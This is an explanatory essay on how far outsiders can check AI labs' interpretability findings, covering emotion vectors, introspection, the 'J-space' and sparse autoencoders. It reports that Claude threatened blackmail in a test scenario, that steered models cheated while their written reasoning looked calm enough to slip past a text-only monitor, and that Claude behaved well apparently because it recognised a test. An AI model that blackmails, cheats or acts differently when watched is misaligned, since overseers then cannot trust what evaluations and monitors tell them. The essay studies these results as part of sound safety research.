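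Van der Ben and colleagues left causal tests to future work, and Hollowell excluded them. Junyuan Hong tried one on Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*. In Anthropic's version of the test, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, scored each activity from its wins and losses, and then repeated the comparisons while adding an emotion vector. Adding emotions associated with favoured activities raised the scores, and the correlation between the strength of that association and the change in scores was 0.85.

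Hong found an even stronger correlation, −0.96, but with the opposite sign. Only three of the 35 emotions he tested shifted the scores in the expected direction. The shifts were also tiny. Adding "content" to Llama lowered the average score by 4.6 points, while adding "blissful" to Claude had raised it by 212.

Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training. He says a positive emotion raises the scores of helpful activities but lowers those of unsafe ones so much that the average falls. He may be partly right, but his earlier trial is evidence against this explanation. With 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, the same model gave the expected sign for all ten emotions he checked. Llama's safety training was the same in both runs, so something in the procedure probably changed. Hong had written his code with an AI coding assistant, and Anthropic's code would have given him a reference to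 compare it with.

The only outside test of the blackmail result seems to be Dejan's *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, published on a company website. It used Gemma4-31B, in a compressed version according to the project page, *Gemotions*. The model chose blackmail in 86% of runs before any steering, and the emotion vectors had only modest effects. The "desperate" vector could therefore have raised the rate by at most 14 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence either way.

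Milder effects have better support. Choi and Weber report in an appendix that they used their emotion directions to make generated text more positive or negative. They also cite a concurrent study by Sun and colleagues, who steered open models along valence and arousal and changed how often the models refused requests or flattered users.

### What outsiders can and cannot settle

Outsiders have made more progress on the claim about models in general than on the other three kinds of claim in such a paper. Valence is a leading dimension in every open model in the table, at least at some layers, and arousal appears under favourable conditions. But nobody has shown that the effects on serious misbehaviour hold across models.

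The method works on open models, but less precisely than the vectors' names suggest. Hong wrote 12 short scenarios that each imply an emotion, such as the death of a dog, and the matching vector ranked first in nine of them. Hollowell ran Gemma's vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents and found the token on which each vector was most active. For 53% of the vectors, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token, a digit in a placeholder for somebody's name. The vectors do detect emotional passages, but "joyful" and "jubilant" may not pick out different things in them.

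The claims that Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself has these directions and that they drive its behaviour remain unchecked. Outsiders cannot verify the baseline blackmail rate of 22%, because Anthropic ran the experiment on an earlier snapshot of the model that it never released. The Decoder reports that the public version rarely resorts to blackmail.

Readers can still dispute how to interpret the numbers. Williams accepts that the vectors affect behaviour but argues that the evidence does not distinguish something like pleasure or distress from related things, such as judging that an outcome is bad or playing a role. If the same vector is active whether Claude or a character in a story is in trouble, it may only track which emotion the text is about.

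Anthropic also proposes to use the vectors as an early warning, raising an alarm when the activation of "desperate" or "panic" rises. The best argument for this is that steering towards desperation sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed calm, so a monitor that only read the text would have missed it. As with the faulty-code alarm, only Anthropic can arrange a test on real conversations.

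### Claims about introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025), Jack Lindsey computed a vector for a concept, added it to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes and named the concept. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection when there had been none. The injection worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

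Outsiders soon reproduced the basic effect in open-weight models. Vogel found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before the end of 2025. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and two larger ones, and its code is public. The open weights also let the researchers measure something Lindsey had not, the probabilities the model computed for each possible answer. The injection changed these probabilities even though the model usually denied that anything had happened.

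It is unclear whether these results count as introspection. Lederman and Mahowald also replicated the effect in open models and examined whether a steered model might report something odd only because it assigns low probability to the preceding text, without having access to the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites a test by Godet that the model passed more often than chance even though it had no yes-or-no question. That makes it less likely that the injection merely biases the model towards answering "yes". Researchers can settle these questions for Qwen by experiment, but they would need Anthropic's help to find out whether the same explanation holds for Claude.

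### The company that sells the model

Anthropic's web page about the emotion paper has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, takes this as a sign of a wider problem. The people with the deepest access to these models often work for the companies that profit from them, and those companies want the public to believe that someone understands the models and can control them. Moller does not accuse Anthropic of inventing results and writes that "none of this disproves the science", but worries about what a company emphasizes and which questions it thinks worth asking. In Moller's view, each paper also implies that the company that found the hidden danger is the one to trust with it.

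Some evidence supports the point about emphasis. The paper's wording is careful, but Anthropic's Chris Olah was bolder at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. Williams reports that Olah said his team finds "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Olah added that he did not know what this meant, but he left out the paper's careful wording about concepts.

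The best reply to Moller is that Anthropic described its method well enough for a doctoral group in Zurich, a lone researcher in North Carolina and a blogger with two graphics cards to test it within months, without needing permission. Hollowell's whole project took about 30 hours of computing on a graphics processor. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov also used the method to check their own finding about the effects of reward on a small Qwen model. The valence geometry also appeared in Apertus, which would not have happened if it were a product of Anthropic's marketing.

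That is a good defence of the geometry but a much weaker one of the blackmail result, which The Decoder put in its opening paragraph. Anthropic has not given outsiders access to the model snapshot that produced the result, and the one attempt to repeat the experiment elsewhere was inconclusive. Moller's objection is therefore strongest against the paper's most alarming claims, because a company that sells safety has the clearest interest in them and readers must rely on its word.

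## The J-space in Claude, shared with outside researchers before publication

Anthropic released a later finding about Claude's internals quite differently. On 6 July 2026, three months after the emotion paper, it published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), together with code, prompts and comments from outsiders who had seen a draft. The researchers reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't, and that it relies on them when an answer takes several steps. They call this set the J-space. Before publication, one of the outsiders had repeated many of the experiments on an open-weight model, with mixed results.

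### The Jacobian lens

After its last layer, a language model multiplies each token's list of activations by a fixed matrix, *W*, to score every possible next token. Activations from the middle layers are harder to interpret. An older technique, the logit lens, applies *W* to them as if they came from the last layer. This works tolerably in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones, because the model does not use the same coordinates in every layer.

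Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how a change in the middle of the network affects the end. Write *h*ₗ(*t*) for the list at layer *l* and token position *t*, and *z*(*t′*) for the final list at position *t′*. Raising one number in *h*ₗ(*t*) very slightly changes every number in *z*(*t′*) a little. The table of all these rates of change is a Jacobian, hence the name Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer the researchers averaged a great many such tables into one:

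*J*ₗ = E [ ∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*) ], for *t′* ≥ *t*

E stands for the average over all positions *t*, over the same and every later position *t′*, and over 1,000 passages of text, each 128 tokens long. To read an activation, they let *J*ₗ stand in for all the remaining layers:

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax( *W* norm( *J*ₗ *h*ₗ ) )

The norm step rescales the list, as the model normally does before applying *W*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These rank every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation inclines the model to produce it, immediately or later.

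Averaging matters because the Jacobian from a single passage mixes what an activation generally inclines the model to say with effects specific to that passage. If a passage goes on to ask for a country's capital, nudging the activations for France would raise the score of "Paris". Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages should largely cancel such effects, leaving the general tendency to say "France". The calculation includes later positions because a model often computes a concept well before saying it. After a character picks up an umbrella, for example, "rain" may be unlikely as the next token but likely to appear in the next sentence.

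The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. The lens only has directions for single tokens, which limits what it can show. Claude's vocabulary splits "blackmail" into pieces, so the lens shows the fragment "black" and a reader has to guess the rest.

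### Swapping a spider for an ant

One experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To finish it correctly, Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers took the directions for "spider" and "ant", measured how much of the activation lay along each, and exchanged the two amounts:

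*h′* = *h* + *V*( *σ*(*c*) − *c* )

Here *V* holds the two directions side by side, *c* holds the two amounts, and *σ* swaps the amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

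The researchers tested whether swapping the direction for "spider" changes Claude's reasoning or only inserts a new answer, since that direction might contain a little of "8". They compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer directly, at different depths in the network. If the first swap only inserted a new answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that Claude uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

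Claude does not use the J-space for everything. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

### What Anthropic released

Repeating these experiments takes white-box access, because a researcher has to run the model's calculation backwards to compute the lens and change activations to make a swap. Anthropic kept Claude's weights closed but released much of the rest. Its 6 July announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), links to a code repository and to a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can see what the lens finds in open-weight models. The repository includes the prompts from the main experiments. By contrast, outsiders who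 rebuilt the emotion vectors had neither the code nor the stories.

Code is useful even when a paper is as detailed as this one. In the main text, Gurnee and colleagues define the lens by its effect on the model's final layer. An appendix says that they used the second-to-last layer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the pseudocode there uses the final layer by default. The two versions performed similarly. Still, a team working from the text alone could choose either layer and not know whether it had matched the original, while having the code would let it easily run both.

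### Comments before publication

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The first is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the paper. According to that theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once. Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible moral status of AI systems, wrote the second with Derek Shiller. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, an Anthropic competitor, wrote the third.

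The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that in late May and early June they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project. The J-space paper was still changing then, partly in response to their queries. They marked the passages discussing results that came after their own first draft, so readers can see roughly what the exchange produced.

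In that draft they objected that the researchers had not shown information entering the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory predicts. A later analysis found that when the input is ambiguous, Claude's early layers represent the ambiguity, and the J-space in later layers quickly settles on one reading. They also thought that 25 concepts at once was a lot, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. Further analysis found that many of the active tokens belonged to the same idea, leaving only about six distinct ideas. They predicted that holding a concept in mind would interfere with other work, and a new test found that it made Claude moderately worse at arithmetic.

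Dehaene and Naccache say two more experiments came directly from their proposals. In one, Claude read a passage that strongly implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and had to either name the concept or avoid it. When the researchers removed the concept's direction from the early part of the J-space, Claude could still name the concept but failed to avoid it about five times as often. In the other, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space hurts Claude's performance only when there is a gap between the two words. Judging by their notes, another suggestion, to test whether Claude notices when a sequence breaks its overall pattern, did not lead to an experiment.

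The notes show the order of events more reliably than their causes, since the team may have planned some of the additions anyway. Even so, over a period of weeks the outside researchers did much of what a good journal referee does.

As usual on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers' own company picked the commentators, and nobody outside it could block the paper. Lindsey's team also decided which requests to act on. A journal editor, by contrast, picks the referees and can refuse to publish until the researchers have answered them.

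Dehaene and Naccache were an obvious choice for their expertise, but the finding supports a theory they have worked on for decades, and a careful editor would also have added somebody who rejects that theory. They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", and Dehaene discloses that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary. Anthropic may have sought a wider range of views in private. Gurnee and colleagues thank 16 other people for comments on earlier versions, among them Michael Graziano, who developed a different theory of consciousness, but those comments are not in the published collection.

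In their published comments, Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has representations it can report and reason with, but they doubt that the researchers have shown these to be parts of a single system. The lens selects directions that affect what the model will later say, so it is less surprising than it looks if those directions also influence the rest of the network widely. The commentators were also unconvinced by one piece of supporting evidence, that parts of the network seem to specialise in copying J-space content, because it rests on averages. A referee might have delayed the paper over these objections. Instead, the claim and the objections came out together, which serves readers well enough if they read both.

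### The same tests on Qwen

Besides commenting, Nanda worked from an advance draft to replicate the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, whom he supervises through the MATS programme. They computed the lens from 25 passages of 128 tokens, mostly taken from the Pile, a public collection of text. They skipped the first four tokens of each passage, where activations were unusually large, and measured effects on the second-to-last layer.

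| Test | Result on Qwen, as Nanda reports it |
|---|---|
| Verbal report: does swapping a concept change which item the model names? | Weak but positive effect |
| Similarity between layers: do the middle layers form a distinct block? | Somewhat similar to Claude but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands |
| Directed modulation: does a concept appear in the lens when the model must hold it in mind while copying other text? | Moderate success |
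| Multilingual prompts | Success, both for reading the concept and for swapping it |
| Prompts with typing errors | Success |
| Associations | Poor scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Facts with a middle step, like the spider question | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Poetry | Failure |
| Arithmetic | Failure |

Nanda concludes that his team replicated the core claims, but the table supports the narrower claim that the lens finds real and sometimes influential concepts in a second model. He counted the association test as a pass because the team's dataset allowed only one correct answer per prompt and, in the examples they looked at, relevant words ranked much higher than others. That reasoning is sensible, but he made the judgement after seeing the scores, and another team might have counted the result as a failure.

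The results for facts with a middle step are more worrying, because they test the same thing as the spider swap. Timing ruled out the sceptic's explanation on Claude, but on Qwen, swapping the answer consistently worked better than swapping the middle step, so that explanation remains possible. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. Some involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other.

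Given a line of poetry ending in "night", Claude had "fight" in its J-space as a planned rhyme before it began the next line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", Claude also changed an earlier word in that line, from "coming" to "morning". For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers of Opus 4.5. Nanda writes that his team's failure to find such effects is "plausibly due to experimenter error or worse model capabilities".

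He had also called Anthropic's arithmetic results particularly compelling, and he could think of no good alternative explanation for the poetry results. His confidence in the J-space therefore rests partly on results from Claude that his own team did not get from Qwen. He says he already expected something like the J-space, so he needed less persuading than most.

### Why the failures are hard to explain

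Nanda's two explanations for the failures are both plausible, but the original result might also depend on something peculiar to Claude or on a flaw in how Anthropic tested it. With Claude's weights, his team could run its own poetry test on Claude. If the planned rhyme appeared, the team's procedure would be sound and the difference would lie in Qwen. If it did not, the team could run Anthropic's code on the same prompts to find where the two procedures differ.

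Outsiders without access to Claude can still narrow down why a result fails to replicate in an open model. Running Anthropic's published code on Qwen could expose a mistake in Nanda's version. They can also try a stronger open model, or check whether Qwen does the sums correctly without writing out its working, since a model that cannot do a task is unlikely to show the right steps internally. This gives outsiders more to test than they had with the emotion vectors. But if the poetry result failed in every open model, Anthropic could reply, perhaps correctly, that Claude is more capable, and nobody outside the company could test that explanation.

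### The cost of a lens

Cost is not what stops outsiders from checking Claude. In a backward pass, a computer works through the model's calculation in reverse to find how every earlier activation affects one number at the end. Computing the lens takes one such pass for each number in the final list, repeated for each passage of text:

backward passes = passages × width

If the width, meaning the length of the model's lists, is 5,000, Anthropic's 1,000 passages would take five million backward passes, and Nanda's 25 would take 125,000, one fortieth as many. Using fewer passages reduces quality only slightly. Gurnee and colleagues found that on Claude the lens beat older methods with as few as ten passages and improved only modestly with more.

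Nanda's team also tried a much larger open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters. Using four passages, they computed its lens in about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. At that rate, 25 passages would take a little over six hours and 1,000 about ten days. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though Nanda says they did not check it very hard. A coding agent given the paper did the programming "pretty well", although he advises others to test the result before trusting it.

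A university group could probably afford this, and Nanda expects the method to be practical even on the largest models. Lack of access is the only thing that keeps outsiders from using it on Claude.

### A new finding in Qwen

Nanda's team also found what Nanda calls interpretative meta-tokens, which Anthropic had not reported. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, and a single one can hold a whole phrase. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, when the kind of text was still unclear, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence", and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". Nanda suspects that the meta-tokens belong to a routine for working out what an ambiguous text is.

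To test this, the team steered Qwen away from the tokens. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun, but in one steered response it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Across six prompts, with 50 responses to each, steering made Qwen worse at recognising puns, rhymes and wordplay. The evidence is thin because the team hand-picked prompts where the tokens were prominent, steering at any single position had no effect, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect. Nanda presents the finding as preliminary and has not ruled out that steering simply disrupts the model.

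Even so, outsiders had built on the J-space, using a model whose vocabulary happens to suit the method, before anyone outside Anthropic could verify it in Claude. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have a similar routine, which the basic lens would miss because a whole question rarely fits into one English token. Gurnee and colleagues describe two ways of extending the lens to longer phrases, but only Anthropic can use them to look for such a routine in Claude.

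### Whether Claude behaves well because it suspects a test

Outsiders again cannot check the result that bears most directly on safety. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, Claude sometimes did threaten blackmail. Anthropic infers that the good behaviour may have depended partly on Claude recognising a test. If so, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

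Nanda finds the readings persuasive but has doubts about the intervention. Removing those directions may only stop the model from writing words such as "fake", and leaving the suspicion out of the response could itself change the outcome. He still expects some real effect, because Claude had avoided blackmail even when it did not voice the suspicion. A useful test would block the words in the output without changing the activations, but only Anthropic could compare the result with that of its own intervention on Claude. Outsiders can at least check the starting blackmail rate of zero while the company still offers Sonnet 4.5.

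Nanda also wants to build a lens for auditing Gemini, Google's own model. Gemini is closed too, so readers outside Google will have the same difficulty with any findings his team publishes about it.

### Who saw the draft

At least 23 people outside the team, including the published commentators, gave feedback on the work before it came out. One was Harvey Lederman, who had tested alternative explanations of Anthropic's introspection results, so the company did not consult only people likely to agree. Dehaene and Naccache were discussing the paper with Lindsey about a month before publication. Nanda does not say when he received his draft, but his team had time to run nine kinds of test and find the meta-tokens before the release.

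Sharing the draft before publication benefited readers because the paper came out together with a test by a competitor's employee, who reported his failures as well as his successes. Anthropic could have given everyone access at the same time by posting the draft in May, but that version would have lacked the analyses added after Dehaene and Naccache's questions.

Researchers who did not get the draft lost some time but little else they needed for their own experiments, since the code and prompts came out with the paper. The delay matters when a coding agent can do much of the replication, because the first team to look will find the easiest results. Those researchers also lost the chance to influence the paper. A critic who noticed a missing control in May could ask Lindsey to run the experiment on Claude, while one who noticed it in July could write a blog post about it. Outsiders have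 few other ways to get a new experiment run on a closed model, and Anthropic decided who could ask while the paper could still be changed.

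## Sparse autoencoders and the release of open tools

Outsiders have had only months to test the emotion vectors and the J-space, but they have worked with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for three years. In that time, companies and volunteers have released many trained SAEs for open models, though Anthropic and OpenAI have not released the ones they trained on Claude and GPT-4. Much of outsiders' work with open models and tools has found fault with the method.

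### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic researchers started from a list of 171 emotion words and computed a direction for each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into thousands or millions of directions, called features, without using such a list, and people work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

Researchers want this because single neurons, the individual entries in a list of activations, rarely represent a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across a distinct but overlapping combination of neurons. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once,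 and an SAE relies on this sparsity to separate them.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU( *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ )

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which switches most features off. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ in those strengths, plus a constant *c*:

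*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts *e*, *b*, *d* and *c* to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, to which every active feature adds, and *λ* sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by ‖*d*ᵢ‖, the length of its direction, because an SAE could otherwise keep the penalty low by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

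Suppose that activations have only two entries and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. Let *c* be zero and *λ* be 0.1. For the activation *x* = (3, 4), some possible strengths give these losses:

| Strengths of the three features | Rebuilt activation | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 0 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
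| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Using one feature gives a lower loss than using two, even though both rebuild *x* perfectly. The loss in the last row is slightly lower still, because reducing the feature's strength lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. If activations near (3, 4) appeared whenever a text mentioned a bridge, training would tend to produce a feature pointing in that direction, and a person reading the texts that activate it could label it "bridge".

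Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features may be active, a design called TopK. With a limit of two, the second and third rows of the table are equally good under the loss.

### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

Two groups developed the method for language models at almost the same time. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) a few weeks before Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, published their work in October 2023. Both followed earlier reports by Lee Sharkey and others. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of Cunningham's team wrote that each group seemed pleasantly surprised to discover the other, and counted the overlap as a form of replication. By May 2024, Cunningham was an author on Anthropic's next major SAE paper.

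Anthropic's 2023 study used a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, far too simple to be useful as a chatbot. The researchers trained SAEs ranging from 512 to 131,072 features and published web pages where anyone could browse the features of 90 of these SAEs. They also included an appendix of advice for people training their own.

Neel Nanda, an invited commentator on Anthropic's dictionary learning paper, immediately tried to replicate its results. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), he describes training an SAE with 16,384 features on a different one-layer model with public weights, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. When he replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 92% of the benefit those activations provided. He could interpret six of the eight ordinary features he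 examined. He concluded that the core results seemed to replicate, and released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and some code that he called very rough.

About 60% of Nanda's features fired extremely rarely, compared with 7% in Anthropic's main run, where another 4% never fired. He guessed that his simpler way of restarting idle features was the cause, and he also acknowledged a bug. But he found that the rare features had nearly identical encoder directions, and that a second training run from a different random start produced the same direction. A reader downloaded one of his SAEs, plotted its weights, and argued in the comments that these features were slowly dying. Anthropic's team then took up Nanda's observation in a note on dying features on the Transformer Circuits Thread, because rarely firing features were taking up most of the capacity of its own largest SAEs.

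In February 2024 a participant in the MATS training programme released *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a set of SAEs for the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The participant credited advice from Anthropic and others with making the SAEs much faster to train.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method worked on a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which nobody had known until then. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained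 the SAE only on text. Another responded to insecure code, and when the researchers held it at five times its highest natural strength, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw.

The paper calls Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". Anthropic did not report the model's size, left the units off some graphs, and released neither the weights nor the SAEs. The SAEs would have been useless without the weights and would have revealed the length of Claude's activation lists, which is a clue to the model's size.

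Readers could still browse features alongside samples of the text that activated them, and judge whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fair label for those samples. But the samples don't show how often the feature stays off when a text mentions the bridge. Measuring that requires testing the feature on new text, and Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring it themselves.

OpenAI followed sixteen days later, on 6 June 2024. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 using 40 billion tokens. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced the release of code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a web page for browsing features of both models. Outsiders could run OpenAI's method on GPT-2 small, a tiny model that was five years old, and look at samples from GPT-4.

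Google DeepMind instead concentrated on models whose weights Google had already published. It released SAEs for Gemma 2 in 2024 as Gemma Scope, and for Gemma 3 in 2025 as Gemma Scope 2. These models were much more capable than GPT-2, and university researchers could now study them without first training their own SAEs.

| Release | Model studied | What outsiders received | Could they rerun the analysis on that model? |
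|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2023 | One-layer model | Paper, training advice, browsable features | No, but they could easily train a similar one |
| Nanda, October 2023 | Another one-layer model | Two SAEs, rough code, tutorial | Yes |
| MATS participant, February 2024 | GPT-2 small | SAEs for every layer | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Paper, browsable features | No |
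| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Paper, browsable features | No |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-2 small | SAEs, code, browsable features | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemma 2 | SAEs | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Gemma 3 | SAEs | Yes |

### Benchmarks and bad news

Once many groups had SAEs for the same models, they could compare the SAEs. SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, scores an SAE on eight measures, including how well it rebuilds activations, whether a single feature can pick out a concept, and whether switching features off removes a piece of knowledge without other damage. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity did not reliably do better on the measures people cared about.

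In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns one direction from labelled examples. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, less than a year after releasing Gemma Scope. Korznikov and colleagues cite the team's finding among several disappointing results on practical tasks, which were one reason they compared SAEs with random baselines.

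They weakened SAEs in three ways. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random initial values. In another, the encoder stayed at its random initial values, so chance largely decided which texts would activate each feature. In the mildest version, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points during training. The table gives reconstruction scores for one SAE design, JumpReLU, and scores on a fact-editing test for another, BatchTopK. The test is to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

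| Version of the SAE | Share of variance explained | Fact-editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The main claim that random baselines match trained SAEs depends on the mildest baseline, which is only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), so training could still turn up to 36% of a direction's squared length toward something useful. The versions with fixed parts did clearly worse on both measures in the table. Still, it is troubling that SAEs with a random half scored about 0.6 on a test that researchers had taken as evidence of real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests,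 not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

They also ran an experiment without a language model. They created 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, mixed about 20 at a time to make artificial activations, and trained SAEs to recover the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. Unlike real concepts, the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, but the researchers expect that more realistic data would have made the task harder.

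### Whether features recur

If SAE features are real parts of a model, two SAEs trained on the same model should find mostly the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 on Llama-3-8B and found that two SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether at least the important features recur across SAEs trained from different random starts. They trained several TopK SAEs on each of ten open models and ranked the features by how much worse the model predicted text when each one was switched off. When comparing two SAEs, they counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had one with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. In five of the models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features were shared, compared with 47–63% of all features.

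They traced this to a few activations in language models that are so large that one direction accounts for most of the variance, up to 99.9%. An SAE must reconstruct that direction, but a TopK SAE can do so equally well with one feature or with a group of features that add up to it, like the two rows in the small example above. Each run produces a different group. Switching off one feature in the group means the rest no longer add up correctly, which does a lot of damage, so these arbitrary features rank highest.

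The same direction also inflates the standard measure of accuracy. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Their code and SAEs are also public.

The repair did not help the rest of the features much. Across the whole set, only 44–68% recurred, with or without it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that recurrence depends heavily on the amount of training data. It compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using a stricter rule that pairs features one to one. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained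 on 50 million shared 29%, yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well. Delisle and Tan used only 5 million tokens, though they passed over them many times, so their 44–68% may be too low for SAEs trained on far more.

Defenders of SAEs can also point to work by Gerasimov and colleagues, whom both papers cite. This work suggests that features that fail to recur from run to run contribute little to the SAE's accuracy, and that groups of them represent much the same information in each run. On this view, the SAE has found something real but divided it into features arbitrarily. That would be reassuring for anyone using SAEs to summarize a model's activations, but less so for anyone who wants to use one particular feature to trigger an alarm.

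### Could critics have done this on closed models?

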